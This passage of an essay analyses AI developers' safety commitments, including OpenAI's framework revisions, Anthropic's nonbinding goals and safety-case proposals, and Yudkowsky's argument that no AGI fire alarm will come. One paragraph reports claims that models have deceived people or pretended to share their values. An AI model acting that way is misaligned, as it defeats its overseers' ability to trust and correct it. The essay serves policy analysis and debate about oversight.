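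OpenAI did write down one exception of this kind. Its 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The exception weakens the commitment, but readers can take it into account from the beginning.

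A developer can also drop an indicator without changing the planned responses. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Its first framework had set the Critical threshold for persuasion at a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. Either way, nobody can now find out whether a model would have crossed the old threshold.

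Popper's test for a rescue is whether the revision exposes its author to new ways of failing. Anthropic's graded roadmap does so to some extent, but the company describes its goals as nonbinding, so missing one would be embarrassing without requiring any action. The new policy may well be a more accurate forecast of Anthropic's behaviour than the old one, but it is a weaker tripwire because it no longer includes the response that mattered most to outsiders.

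*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes holding developers to the commitments that people might have written in 2020. It suggests that people would have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive them or pretended to share their values, and argues that models have since done this or come close. But the essay's author chose these triggers after the events. Developers could avoid that problem by using their actual past policies. With each new model, Anthropic could state whether its 2023 policy would have required a pause, and OpenAI could do the same with its first framework. Both could still revise their rules, and readers could see what each revision changed in practice.

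In late September OpenAI went further and proposed reversing the burden of proof. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Work would stop unless somebody had made the case that it was safe, rather than continue until somebody showed that a model was dangerous, as it does under an if-then commitment. That would deal better with Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, although a company that judges its own safety case can still accept a poor one.

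### An alarm that everyone accepts

Each of these commitments binds only one company. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that AGI is close. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

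Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to act on warning signs because they fear looking foolish in front of others. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing. Yudkowsky expected many signs of AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, which leaves each person to "either act despite that, or not act" (reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017).

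The essay also describes a panel of prominent AI researchers who found it much easier to express general confidence than to make a specific prediction. Most of them thought AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one chose a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles like Etzioni's about the trophy and the bag. Within months, results on them improved unexpectedly, though not to 80%.

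Several events that could have served as alarms have since happened. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when machines passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation, daily life "just kept going". *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have been an alarm if people had agreed beforehand on what it meant. AI reached that standard in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but this did not settle whether AGI had arrived.

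The mathematical results of late 2026 are a harder test of the argument, because nobody could dispute that they had happened. Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a warning sign, but it carries much less weight in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. OpenAI's 2025 framework specified no response to mathematical results. Its threshold for Critical self-improvement is a superhuman AI research scientist, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

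So far, the reactions are what Yudkowsky predicted, but some people who were unmoved by the Riemann proof had good reason to be. Both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had recorded in advance that solving a famous mathematical problem would hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They had never considered such a proof a warning sign, so fear of embarrassment doesn't explain their lack of reaction. Also, only two weeks have passed since the proof, and governments seldom act that quickly.

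OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that an event can stop work at a leading company without any agreement about AGI. Unlike a proof, the Hugging Face break-in had a victim and an obvious remedy. By contrast, Anthropic tried to build something like a shared alarm by announcing thresholds years ahead, but when its models approached them, the evidence was too ambiguous to get anyone else to act.

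A single counterexample could refute Yudkowsky's claim, but the claim has no deadline. A fair entry might be that he is wrong if, by the end of 2028, at least three leading developers or two major governments cite the same AI result as their reason for jointly slowing development. They would most likely do this by agreeing in advance on what result would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI now advocates compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, but it has not proposed a threshold for either.
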